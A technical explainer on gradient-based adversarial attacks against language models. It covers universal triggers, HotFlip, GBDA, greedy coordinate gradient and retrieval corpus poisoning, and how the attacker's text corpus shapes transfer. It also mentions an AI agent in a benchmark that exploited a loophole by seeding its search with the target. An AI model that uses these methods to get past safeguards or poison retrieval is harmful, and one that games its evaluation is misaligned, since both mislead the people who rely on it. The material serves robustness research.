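# Gradient-based attacks on language models and how the choice of text corpus affects their generalisation

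## What these attacks are and which texts they depend on

A gradient-based attack on a language model uses derivatives computed inside the model to search for a short piece of text that makes it fail. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) attacked a neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They found three words, none expressing praise or blame. Putting these words in front of every positive review cut the network's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. This was a recurrent network, a type that transformers have since largely replaced, but transformers have the same weakness. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports a five-token sequence that cut the accuracy of DistilBERT, a compact transformer, from 89.2% to 2.4% on positive reviews.

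Such a sequence is called a trigger, or a suffix when it comes at the end of the input. Searching for a trigger requires a body of text, and the choice of text can affect both which trigger the search finds and where else that trigger works.

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The model uses the embeddings to compute an output, such as the probability that a review is positive. The loss measures how far this output is from a chosen answer. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the right answer. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input, either to raise the loss on the right answer (an untargeted attack) or to lower it on a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The gradient is the set of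 derivatives of the loss with respect to the embeddings, and it gives the direction in which a small change to a token's embedding would change the loss fastest.

Text does not allow small changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that pixel values are continuous and text is discrete, so a slightly shifted embedding may not match any word. Attackers therefore use the gradient to estimate which swap of one whole token for another would help the attack.

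Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, and having them is called white-box access. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses a stricter definition, in which a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. An attacker who has the weights but not the training data falls into NIST's intermediate "gray-box" class. Research on triggers mostly uses the looser definition, as do the sections below. The difference still matters because anyone can download an open model's weights without learning what text its developers trained it on.

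### One input or any input

The earlier gradient attacks on text changed one input at a time. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) changed a single character in a news item about Soweto. A classifier that had labelled the item world news with 57% confidence then labelled it science and technology with 95% confidence. The change was tailored to that item and found using only the gradient on it, so the attack needed no corpus.

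A universal trigger is one sequence meant to work on any input from some distribution. The idea came from image classification, where researchers had found single faint patterns that mislead a classifier when added to most photographs. In the text version, as Wallace and colleagues set it up, the attacker looks for the trigger $s$ that attains

$$\min_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[L(y', f(s,x))\big]$$

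Here $f(s,x)$ is the model's output on an input $x$ with the trigger in front of it, $y'$ the wrong answer the attacker wants and $L$ the loss. The expectation runs over the whole distribution $D$, for instance every film review that anybody might write. Nobody can compute that. In practice the attacker takes $n$ actual texts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and minimises the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(y', f(s,x_i))$$

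These $n$ texts are the optimisation corpus. The search also averages the gradient over them (usually a batch at a time), so it tends to select tokens that help on these texts in particular. The trigger may then overfit to peculiarities of the sample, or the sample may come from the wrong distribution.

Work on images gives some idea of how much the second problem weakens an attack. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists dependence on the original training images among the main challenges for universal attacks. One method in its comparison, given the ImageNet photographs used to train the classifiers, changed 94.3% of the predictions of the network VGG16 and 90.1% of those of ResNet152. With photographs from a different collection, COCO, the rate fell only to 92.2% on VGG16 but to 79.9% on ResNet152. There is no particular reason to expect the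 same numbers for text.

### Four bodies of text, and a fifth in retrieval

Four bodies of text are easily confused in discussions of these attacks. The pre-training corpus is what the model's developers originally trained it on. The task data are the labelled examples that turned the model into, say, a sentiment classifier. The optimisation corpus is what the attacker averages over while searching for the trigger. The test text is what the attacker, or a researcher acting as the attacker, later tries the trigger on.

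Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, chose the texts for pre-training, fine-tuning, trigger search and testing separately. They attacked prompt-based classifiers, which choose a label based on the word a language model predicts at a masked position. For example, such a classifier can label a film review by adding "It was a ___ movie" and checking whether the model fills the gap with "good" or "bad". The researchers used RoBERTa-large, which was pre-trained on general text, and for most tasks fine-tuned it on only 16 labelled examples per class. They searched for each trigger on 512 examples from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, without using any data from the tasks. They then tested the triggers on six datasets, ranging from film reviews to fake news.

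In the film-review experiment, by contrast, the task data, the optimisation corpus and the test text all come from one dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on its development portion and tested them on its test portion. This is a sound way to show that a trigger is universal within the dataset, but it does not show whether the trigger exploits the model's handling of English or a feature of this set of reviews.

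Wikitext is unrelated to the six tasks, but it probably overlaps with RoBERTa's pre-training data, since Wikipedia is standard pre-training material (Xu and colleagues give it as an example). An optimisation corpus described as "general" because it is not specific to the task may therefore still overlap with the pre-training corpus.

Search systems add a fifth body of text, the retrieval collection, which is the set of passages the system can return. A dense retriever turns queries and passages into vectors and ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, optimised 50-token passages so that their vectors were as similar as possible to those of a set of training queries, then inserted the passages into the collection. This is called corpus poisoning, which is confusing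 because the attack changes the retrieval collection and no training data. The optimisation corpus consists of queries, and an attacker may not have any. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes access to a set of user queries as a strong assumption that does not match how real attacks usually work.

| | Wallace and colleagues, film reviews | Xu and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues, attack on Contriever |
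|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training corpus | Text behind the word embeddings | RoBERTa's general corpus | Contriever's unlabelled text |
| Task data | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 16 or 64 examples per class | None |
| Optimisation corpus | Development portion of the same dataset | 512 Wikitext examples per trigger | Training queries from Natural Questions or MS MARCO |
| Test text | Test portion of the same dataset | Six classification datasets | Held-out queries, plus queries from other datasets |
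| Retrieval collection | – | – | 8,600 to 8.8 million passages |

### Kinds of generalisation

A trigger can keep working on new text, on a new task or on a new model, but success in one of these cases is only weak evidence that it will work in the others.

The easiest test of generalisation is unseen text from the same source. Zhong and colleagues optimised a single passage on the training questions of Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. The retriever Contriever ranked that passage in its top 20 results for 84.2% of the dataset's held-out questions.

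Cross-domain transfer means that an attack succeeds on text from a different domain or dataset than the one it was optimised on, with the model unchanged. An attack on Contriever using 50 passages optimised on Natural Questions succeeded for 94.1% of the queries in FiQA, a dataset of financial questions, and 69.6% of those in ArguAna, so the domain affects the success rate.

Transfer to another task changes both the text and what the model is used for. Xu and colleagues searched only for triggers that made RoBERTa mispredict hidden words in Wikitext. The best set then flipped an average of 49.9% of correct predictions across the six classification tasks, compared with about 18% for random-word triggers of the same length (the average of the six figures in the paper). But fine-tuning had also changed the weights, so the attacked models differed somewhat from the one whose gradients were used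 in the search. The triggers became less effective with more training examples per class.

Cross-model transfer occurs when an attack succeeds on a model whose gradients the attacker did not use. Zhong and colleagues found that passages optimised for Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against similar models, including a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, and never against a different family of retrievers. Although the attack transferred from general questions to financial ones, it almost always failed against a further-trained version of the same retriever.

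Moving an attack to a different model does not always make it less effective. Wallace and colleagues built a trigger to make a reading-comprehension model give a fixed wrong answer to "why" questions. It worked on 31.6% of these questions with the original model and 49.7% with a different model that they had not used in the search.

### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. Researchers can choose which inputs to test and what counts as achieving the goal.

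The same three-word trigger, tested on the same film reviews, can be given three different success rates. The network classified 86.2% of positive reviews correctly before the attack and 29.1% after it. If we assume for simplicity that the trigger never corrected a review the network had previously got wrong, it changed 57.1% of the predictions. Research on images usually reports this figure, the share of all inputs whose prediction changes, and calls it the fooling ratio. Xu and colleagues count only inputs that the model classified correctly beforehand, which gives 57.1/86.2, or 66%. Counting all positive reviews labelled negative after the attack, including those already mislabelled before it, gives 71%.

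The gaps are much larger when the attacker gets several tries. Wallace and colleagues report each trigger separately, while Xu and colleagues try a set of three and count a success if any one of them changes the prediction. If each trigger independently flipped 20% of inputs, the set would score $1-0.8^3$, or 48.8%. Real triggers probably overlap in the inputs they flip, so the actual boost is likely smaller, and the random-word baseline also gets three tries. Still, 49.9% from a set of three isn't directly comparable to a single trigger's score.

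In retrieval, Zhong and colleagues count an attack on a query as successful if at least one attack passage appears in the top 20 results, even if it ranks nineteenth, below eighteen good ones. The result also depends on how many passages the attacker inserts. Against the fine-tuned Contriever, one passage succeeded on 0.5% of Natural Questions queries, which alone would make the model look safe, but ten succeeded on 52.5% and fifty on 80.9%. The researchers grouped similar queries and optimised one passage for each group, so the passages aren't repeated attempts at one target.

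Some criteria are stricter. For the reading-comprehension attack, Wallace and colleagues required the model's answer to match the target phrase exactly. Ebrahimi and colleagues counted a misclassification only if the classifier's confidence in the wrong label passed a threshold, and reported how success varied with that threshold.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attacks on chat models' refusals fail for reasons like this. In one case, an earlier study reported that its method beat a gradient-based one by 89% to 31%. The study sampled 392 responses per request for its own method and counted a success if any one of them succeeded, but it used only one response for the gradient-based method. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries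 with probability $1-0.99^{392}$, about 98%.

Chat models bring a further difficulty, since somebody or some program must judge whether a response counts as a success. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. They also suspect that nonsensical suffixes may provoke garbled responses which judges mistake for successes. That would inflate the scores of exactly the attacks that gradient search tends to produce.

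Comparisons of optimisation corpora are therefore most informative within a single study that changes the text but keeps the model, the number of triggers and the success criterion fixed. Even these comparisons can be noisy. On news-topic classification, Xu and colleagues report 43.9% for their best trigger set, but this is an average over four prompt templates with a spread of ±38.3 points, which would hide a difference of five or ten points between two corpora.

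## How gradient search finds adversarial tokens

An attacker looking for a universal trigger $s$ minimises $J(s)$, the average loss on the $n$ texts of the optimisation corpus, which stand in for the whole distribution. Two attackers with the same model, target answer and code but different texts are therefore minimising different functions. Trying every trigger is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token triggers and testing each one means running the model on all $n$ texts. Even changing one token of a three-token trigger allows about 90,000 possible swaps.

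### The replacement rule

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced for attacks on single inputs, avoids most of this work by estimating the effect of every swap from one gradient. Suppose the token at some position of the trigger has the embedding $e$, and let $g$ be the gradient of $J$ with respect to $e$. If a token with embedding $e'$ takes its place, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight-line function around $e$, gives

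$$J(e')\approx J(e)+(e'-e)\cdot g$$

The term $J(e)$ is the same for every candidate. According to the estimate, then, the best replacement is

$$\underset{e'\in\mathcal{V}}{\arg\min}\;(e'-e)\cdot g$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ contains the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary. A negative score predicts that the swap will lower the loss. The current token scores zero, so if no candidate scores below zero, the estimate offers no reason to change anything. Since $e\cdot g$ is also the same for all candidates, an attacker who only needs a ranking can compute $e'\cdot g$ alone.

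Ebrahimi and colleagues derived the rule for characters, representing each one as a one-hot vector. This vector has an entry for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character present and 0 everywhere else. Swapping *a* for *b* subtracts 1 from the entry for *a* and adds 1 to the entry for *b*, so the estimated change in loss is the derivative with respect to *b*'s entry minus the derivative with respect to *a*'s. The embedding version follows from the chain rule, because looking up an embedding multiplies a one-hot vector by the embedding table.

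One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the gradient at every position. The search then takes one dot product per vocabulary token, and Wallace and colleagues found that all these dot products together took less computation than a forward pass in every model they attacked.

Researchers still use the rule almost unchanged. *CamoDocs* (2026) applies it to documents that an attacker plants in a retrieval collection. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it defensively, to alter a model's written reasoning so that a "student" model trained on that reasoning without permission learns less. The loss here is the student's loss on test data, and the rule selects the combination of position and token predicted to increase it most.

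Wallace and colleagues used the rule to find universal triggers by averaging the gradient over a batch of texts that all contain the same trigger. Because the score is linear in $g$, a swap's score on the batch is the average of its scores on the individual texts. With the usual classification loss, the gradient generally shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the attacker's target answer. Texts on which the trigger already works therefore have little effect on the next swap, while those on which it works worst tend to have the most.

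### The same candidates on two corpora

An invented example shows how the texts affect which token the search chooses. It uses two-dimensional embeddings, though real ones typically have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The current token has the embedding (0.2, 0.1). Candidate A is at (−0.4, 0.3), so choosing it would move the embedding by (−0.6, 0.2). Candidate B is at (0.1, 0.9), so choosing it would move the embedding by (−0.1, 0.8).

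Suppose that averaging over corpus 1 gives the gradient (1.0, −0.5). A then scores (−0.6)(1.0) + (0.2)(−0.5) = −0.7, while B scores (−0.1)(1.0) + (0.8)(−0.5) = −0.5, and the attacker takes A. Corpus 2 gives a different gradient and the opposite choice:

| Optimisation corpus | Gradient | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus 1 | (1.0, −0.5) | −0.70 | −0.50 | A |
| Corpus 2 | (0.2, −1.0) | −0.32 | −0.82 | B |
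| Equal mix | (0.6, −0.75) | −0.51 | −0.66 | B |

Every row uses the same model, current trigger and candidates. B wins on the equal mix because it trails A by only 0.2 on corpus 1 and leads by 0.5 on corpus 2. A would win only if corpus 1 supplied more than five sevenths of the texts, or about 71%.

Here both tokens have negative scores on both corpora, so an attacker with the wrong corpus would get a weaker trigger, but one that still helps. Adding a candidate C at (−0.8, −0.4) gives a worse case. C scores −0.75 on corpus 1, beating A, but +0.3 on corpus 2, where the swap should make the attack less effective. An attacker who only has corpus 1 can't see this, because C looks like the best token available. On the equal mix, C scores −0.225, the worst of the three.

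The effect of the corpus can also build up during a search. The attacker recomputes the gradient after each token swap, so once searches on two corpora lead to different tokens, their later gradients depend on different triggers as well as different texts. The same corpus can also lead to different triggers. Wallace and colleagues restarted their search from several random triggers and reached similar final losses, which they took to mean that many effective triggers exist. Triggers with similar losses on the optimisation corpus may still perform differently on other text.

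### Checking the estimate against the model

The Taylor estimate is reliable for small moves, and replacing a token is not a small move. In the example, the current embedding is about 0.22 long and the move to B is about 0.81 long. The leading term that the estimate omits is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e'-e)^{\top}H(e'-e)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Along a given direction this term grows with the square of the distance, so the token with the best score may not be the one that lowers the loss most.

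Attackers therefore use the gradient as a filter. They keep the $k$ candidates with the best scores, run the model with each one in place, and compare the actual losses. Wallace and colleagues used 20 candidates per position for film reviews and 100 for the text generator GPT-2. They report that checking more candidates greatly improved the film-review attack. *CamoDocs* adds a second filter before the loss comparison, keeping only the candidates to which a language model assigns the highest probability.

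*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compares the true rank of replacement words with their rank under the Taylor estimate used to filter them, and finds most of the good replacements near the top of the estimated ranking. This suggests taking a few top candidates from every position. The HotFlip variant that the paper criticises instead picks one position at random and tests the top 150 candidates there, many of which are probably poor. This variant can also get stuck. In a two-token passage, if no candidate at one position helps, the next step has a 50% chance of searching that position again, and if no candidate at either position helps, the search keeps repeating without progress.

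Wallace and colleagues compared candidate tokens on the same batch of texts that they had used to compute the gradient, so a token that happened to suit those texts had an advantage in both steps. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search for a benign purpose, finding prompts that get a language model to perform a task such as sentiment classification without further training. It computed the gradient on one batch, compared candidates on a separate batch, and used withheld development data to choose the best prompt from the whole search. This reduces overfitting to a small sample, but not to the dataset if all the texts come from the same one.

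Re-scoring also can't recover a good token that the gradient left off the list. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) tests HotFlip on models modified to have misleading gradients. On the original sentiment model, a single swap changed the prediction for 31.7% of texts. On one modified model, changing the prediction for a similar share (31.4%) took two swaps, because the search typically used the first one on the opening token. One extra swap is a fairly small delay, but a different modification, which directed the search to common function words such as "the", delayed the attack much more.

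### What beam search adds

A greedy search keeps only the best trigger found so far. This works badly when tokens are useful mainly in combination. Suppose the loss is 2.0, and candidates A and B for the first position lower it to 1.6 and 1.7. A greedy search keeps A. If the best second token then lowers the loss to 1.5 after A but to 0.6 after B, the greedy search has discarded the better pair. Beam search keeps the best $b$ partial solutions at each step, so with $b=2$ it would have found the pair that reaches 0.6.

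In the original HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search and scored each sequence of changes solely by adding up the changes' estimated effects. The first estimate came from the gradient on the original text, and each later one from a new gradient on the text with the earlier changes made. With a beam of width $b$ and at most $r$ changes, this takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every change exactly would take on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes for a text of $L$ characters and an alphabet of $|V|$ characters. For a 200-character text, a 70-character alphabet, a beam of 10 and 20 changes, the estimates take roughly 200 passes in each direction, while exact testing would take roughly 2.8 million forward passes.

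Wallace and colleagues combined beam search with exact re-scoring. They worked through the trigger from left to right, extended each partial trigger with its top candidate tokens, and kept the sequences with the lowest actual loss on the batch. For reading comprehension, they used 20 candidates and a beam of 5, so they tested up to 100 sequences at each position.

The benefit of beam search depends on the task. Ebrahimi and colleagues found greedy search less effective than beam search against their news classifier, especially when they required a confident misclassification. Wallace and colleagues found that beam search made little or no difference to classification but helped substantially with reading comprehension. Perhaps the words of a classification trigger each contribute something on their own, while those of a reading-comprehension trigger depend more on one another. Consistent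 with this, shuffling the trigger words around the target answer for "why" questions cut the success rate from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%, although the triggers for other question types lost much less. *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (2021) reports something similar for a method that edits a text until a classifier changes its label. Some edits seemed to affect the label only in combination, and widening the beam reduced the share of texts for which the method found no solution.

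Greedy coordinate gradient (2023) builds on this work. It uses gradients to find candidate token replacements at every position of a suffix, then keeps the one that most reduces the actual loss.

### Searching between the tokens

Another approach is to search over continuous embeddings and convert the result to text afterwards. This lets the attacker use ordinary gradient descent, which works well on images, and add any other differentiable goal to the loss. The conversion is difficult because most points in embedding space don't correspond to a token.

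The simplest version takes a small step against the gradient and rounds the result to the nearest token. In the example with corpus 1, a step of 0.1 times the gradient moves the embedding from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.15). The starting token is still the nearest, so rounding cancels the step. A step of 0.3 times the gradient reaches (−0.1, 0.25), which is slightly closer to A. Wallace and colleagues tried this kind of search and found it converged more slowly than the HotFlip rule.

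Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, looked for a single vector $\delta$ that they could add to the embedding of every token in every text. They maximised the average loss on the right answer over a set of training texts while limiting the vector's length:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(y_i,f(x_i+\delta))\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

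The vector is universal across texts and tokens, so "the" and "delightful" receive the same shift. With $\epsilon=0.2$, it reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used transformer, from 92.9% to 58.5% on film reviews. With a random vector of the same length, accuracy was 93.1%, so the drop depended on the shift's direction.

The attack didn't need many texts. With $\epsilon=0.15$, accuracy after the attack showed no trend as the share of training data used rose from 10% to 90%. However, the nine results fall into two tight groups, one near 59% and the other near 66%. It looks as though the optimisation reached one of two solutions each time, and which one it reached mattered more than the amount of text.

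An attacker who can only submit text to a model cannot add a vector to its embeddings. Rounding is also unlikely to help, because the shift is deliberately small. On the film reviews, tokens kept about 84% of their five nearest neighbours on average. Gao and Oates instead found each token's closest neighbour after the shift and, in each text, replaced only the token that was farthest from that neighbour. They give examples but no success rate. In one example, changing "the bears sniffed" to "a bears sniffed" makes a grammatical acceptability classifier switch its answer from acceptable to unacceptable. The new answer is correct, so this is hardly a successful attack. Gao and Oates acknowledge that their edited sentences are unlikely to be acceptable English.

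Ebrahimi and colleagues provide indirect evidence that embedding-space attacks and text attacks exploit partly different weaknesses. HotFlip fooled their ordinary news classifier on 98.2% of texts. Training the classifier to resist noise in its embeddings lowered that rate only to 87.4%, while training it on real character swaps lowered it to 69.3%. The comparison somewhat favours the character swaps, because HotFlip generated both those training examples and the test attacks.

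Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, optimised a probability distribution over tokens at each position. Their method, GBDA, edits one input at a time. For an input of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, it adjusts a matrix $\Theta$ with $n\times V$ entries, one for each token at each position. During the search, the model receives a weighted average of token embeddings,

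$$e(\pi_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{V}\pi_{i,j}\,e_j$$

where $\pi_{i,j}$ is the weight of token $j$ at position $i$. To obtain the weights, GBDA adds random noise $\gamma$ to the entries of $\Theta$ and applies a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

$$\pi_{i,j}=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j}+\gamma_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V}\exp\big((\Theta_{i,v}+\gamma_{i,v})/T\big)}$$

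The Gumbel-softmax uses Gumbel noise to approximate drawing a token at random while remaining differentiable. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, almost all the weight falls on one token.

The quantity that GBDA minimises has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,(1-\text{BERTScore})$$

The loss $\ell$ falls to zero once a wrong label outscores the right one by a set margin. NLL measures how improbable the new text is under a language model, so it penalises clumsy wording. BERTScore measures how similar the new text is in meaning to the original. The two $\lambda$ values set the weight of fluency and similarity relative to attack success. A search that only swaps tokens can filter out awkward candidates, but GBDA can balance all three aims throughout the optimisation.

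GBDA's results can depend on a corpus even though it doesn't average over a set of texts. For the attack on BERT, Guo and colleagues measured fluency with a language model they had trained on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103, so the fluency scores depended partly on how Wikipedia is written.

The attacker gets real text by drawing tokens from the optimised distribution. A low loss during the search doesn't guarantee that the drawn text will work, because the loss was computed on mixtures of tokens. An equal mixture of A and B from the earlier example has the embedding (−0.15, 0.6), which belongs to neither token, and the model's output for it may differ from its output for either one. Guo and colleagues therefore drew up to 100 texts for each input and stopped at the first that the model misclassified. Under this procedure, BERT's accuracy on news topics fell from 95.1% to 2.5%. Converting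 the chosen tokens to ordinary text and back changed about 2% of them, and the reported accuracies already account for this.

The penalties improved the wording but did not always preserve meaning. In one news item about opening accession talks, GBDA changed "the European Commission" to "the eurozone Union" and Turkey to Barcelona. Without the fluency penalty, the same item contained fragments such as "Thecom Commission". GBDA also can't insert or delete tokens, and its matrix is far larger than most attacks need. A 50-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000 give 1.5 million adjustable numbers, often to change only a few words.

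### Comparing search methods on a neutral task

Published attack results don't reliably show which search method is best, because the studies use different models, targets and computing budgets. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI coding agents design attack algorithms, includes a benchmark that gives every method the same task and budget. Each method has to find a 15-token suffix that makes a language model produce a particular sequence of 10 random tokens, with no other request in the input. Because the target has no meaning, a method can't benefit from exploiting the kinds of answers a model tends to give.

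The benchmark covers 33 existing methods. Where a method had task-specific additions, the researchers removed them and kept the basic optimisation procedure. Every method gets the same amount of computation and is scored by its loss on target sequences that were not used to develop the new algorithms. The agents developed these algorithms on three models. Two other models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, were used only for the final evaluation.

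Averaged over all five models, greedy coordinate gradient reached a loss of 4.43, the method of Wallace and colleagues 8.23, *AutoPrompt* 9.24 and GBDA 11.01 (lower is better). Continuous search isn't always worse, since a version based on projected gradient descent scored 4.44. GBDA is at a disadvantage because Guo and colleagues designed it to edit existing text for a classifier, and the benchmark leaves out its fluency and similarity penalties. *Claudini* cautions that a low rank on this task doesn't make a method weak in general.

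Greedy coordinate gradient also depends on its settings, and an automated search over them improved its score from 4.43 to 3.26. The best existing method after such tuning reached 2.51. The two best algorithms designed by the agents averaged 1.85, and both beat that tuned method on the two held-out models. But on Llama-2-7B, one of the development models, they scored 4.17 and 4.49, worse than the 3.05 scored by greedy coordinate gradient with tuned settings.

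Even this task had a loophole, because the suffix is longer than the target and can contain it, so the model may simply repeat the target. One agent found that starting the search from the target gave very low losses, and the researchers excluded that result from their main comparison.

The benchmark also has no optimisation corpus. Each suffix has to make the model produce one target sequence from an otherwise empty request, and the search starts again for every new target. The held-out targets and models test whether an algorithm can find new suffixes for them, but the benchmark never tries a finished suffix on a second text. A method could therefore rank first and still produce triggers that work only on the texts used to find them.

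## Attacks optimised on the task's own data

An attacker who wants to make a film-review classifier fail can search for a trigger on film reviews, since the trigger has to work on those texts. Wallace and colleagues searched on the task's own data for three tasks. For sentiment classification and natural language inference, they optimised each trigger on the development portion of the dataset and tested it on the test portion. The test portion of SQuAD, their question-answering dataset, is not public, so they searched on 2,000 examples held out from its training data and tested on the development portion.

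### Sentiment, inference and question answering

Besides the three-word trigger for positive film reviews described earlier, Wallace and colleagues found one for negative reviews, which cut accuracy on them from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 46% with one word, 29.1% with three and 13% with ten, so one word caused roughly half the drop that ten did. Whole words were not necessary against a second classifier, which builds its word representations from characters. Four characters chosen by the search lowered its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

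The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) consists of sentence pairs. Given a premise such as "Two dogs are running through a field", a model has to decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). Wallace and colleagues put a single trigger word in front of every hypothesis. They averaged the gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, so that the same word would work on both. The table gives each model's accuracy without a trigger and its average accuracy with the five best trigger words for each correct label.

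| Correct label | ESIM, before | ESIM, after | Decomposable Attention, before | Decomposable Attention, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% | 0.8% | 89.5% | 0.5% |
| Neutral | 84.6% | 3.8% | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% | 78.3% | 84.8% | 66.6% |

The attacker can also choose which error the model makes. Decomposable Attention labelled 99.4% of entailment pairs as contradictions when "nobody" was added in front of the hypothesis, and 94.2% as neutral when the added word was "sad".

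In SQuAD, a model answers a question by selecting a few words from a paragraph. The attackers chose a false answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where" questions, put it at the start of every paragraph, and then optimised the words around it. Compared with inserting the false answer alone, adding the optimised words raised the rate at which the attacked model, BiDAF, returned exactly the false answer from 0.6% to 31.6% for "why" questions, from 13.8% to 48.3% for "who" questions and from 16.9% to 46.7% for "where" questions. The search added relatively little for "when" questions, where the rate rose from 28.6% to 44.0%.

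The optimised words in a trigger still work with a different false answer. When Wallace and colleagues changed only the answer, success on "why" questions rose to 44.5%. The trigger's position matters more. Moving triggers from the start of the paragraph to the end cut success on "who" and "when" questions by more than half, although it slightly raised success on "why" questions.

### Trigger words and biases in the dataset

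Many of the SNLI triggers exploit a flaw that researchers had already found in the dataset. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses took shortcuts. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, though without the premise it should have done little better than the 34.3% achieved by always choosing the most common label. Workers often used negation to write false sentences, and wrote true ones by replacing "dog" with "animal" or adding "outdoors". The example in their instructions contained both "animal" and "outdoors", which may have suggested these changes.

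To find the words that give a label away, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

PMI is zero if the word $w$ is as common under label $c$ as it is overall. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 90% of those containing a particular word are contradictions, the word's PMI with contradiction is $\log(0.9/0.333)$, or about 1. Both research groups added 100 to the raw counts so that very rare words would not dominate the ranking.

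Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in SNLI by this measure and checked where their triggers fell. All ten triggers they list for "contradiction" are in the top 3%, and "nobody" ranks first. Eight of the ten for "neutral" are in the top 2%. The match is much weaker for "entailment", where only five of the ten are in the top 5% and "conspicuous" is in the bottom quarter. The entailment triggers are also the least effective. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap for every pair.

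Words with high pointwise mutual information with the contradiction label also work as triggers, without any gradient search. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of entailment hypotheses cut the accuracy of Decomposable Attention on them to 2.3%, 1.5% and 3.8%, respectively. Someone with a copy of SNLI and no access to the model could have found these triggers by counting words. Such cues are fairly rare in SNLI, where none of the five words most associated with contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of contradiction hypotheses, but the attack puts one in every hypothesis.

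Gururangan and colleagues provide separate evidence that models of this kind rely on the bias. They split the SNLI test set into pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. ESIM scored 92.6% on the first group and 71.3% on the second, while Decomposable Attention scored 92.4% and 69.4%.

A trigger that exploits a bias in SNLI may not work on another dataset, especially if the model was also trained on different data. A model trained on SNLI has learnt the bias, so it might well still treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction in sentences from news reports. A model trained on different data would do so only if those data had a similar bias.

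MultiNLI, a later inference dataset with more varied genres, shares some of SNLI's biases. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 53.9% on it, well above the 35.4% for always choosing the most common label but below its score on SNLI. Negation is a strong sign of contradiction in both datasets. By contrast, "cat" probably became a sign of contradiction in SNLI because so many of the original photos showed dogs. The trigger "nobody" should therefore also work on models trained on MultiNLI, while "cats", another SNLI trigger, should do worse. Wallace and colleagues did not test this. For each task, they attacked only models trained on the same dataset, and they left triggers that work across datasets or tasks to future research.

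Word associations explain much less of the SQuAD attack. The optimised "why" trigger does contain "because", the word most typical of the text just before answers to "why" questions. But the "who" trigger contains "how", which never occurs in the four words before an answer to a "who" question. Wallace and colleagues built other triggers at random from the ten most typical words for each question type. The best of 20 attempts succeeded on 25.5% of "who" questions, about half the rate of the optimised trigger, and on no "why" questions.

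The SQuAD triggers seem to exploit a tendency of the model instead. When Wallace and colleagues reduced every question to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", the attack succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. The model apparently selects something of the right type, such as a date, where an answer would normally appear. This tendency could well extend to other collections of questions, since questions about dates are common elsewhere too, though the experiment used only SQuAD.

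### Triggers that read like ordinary phrases

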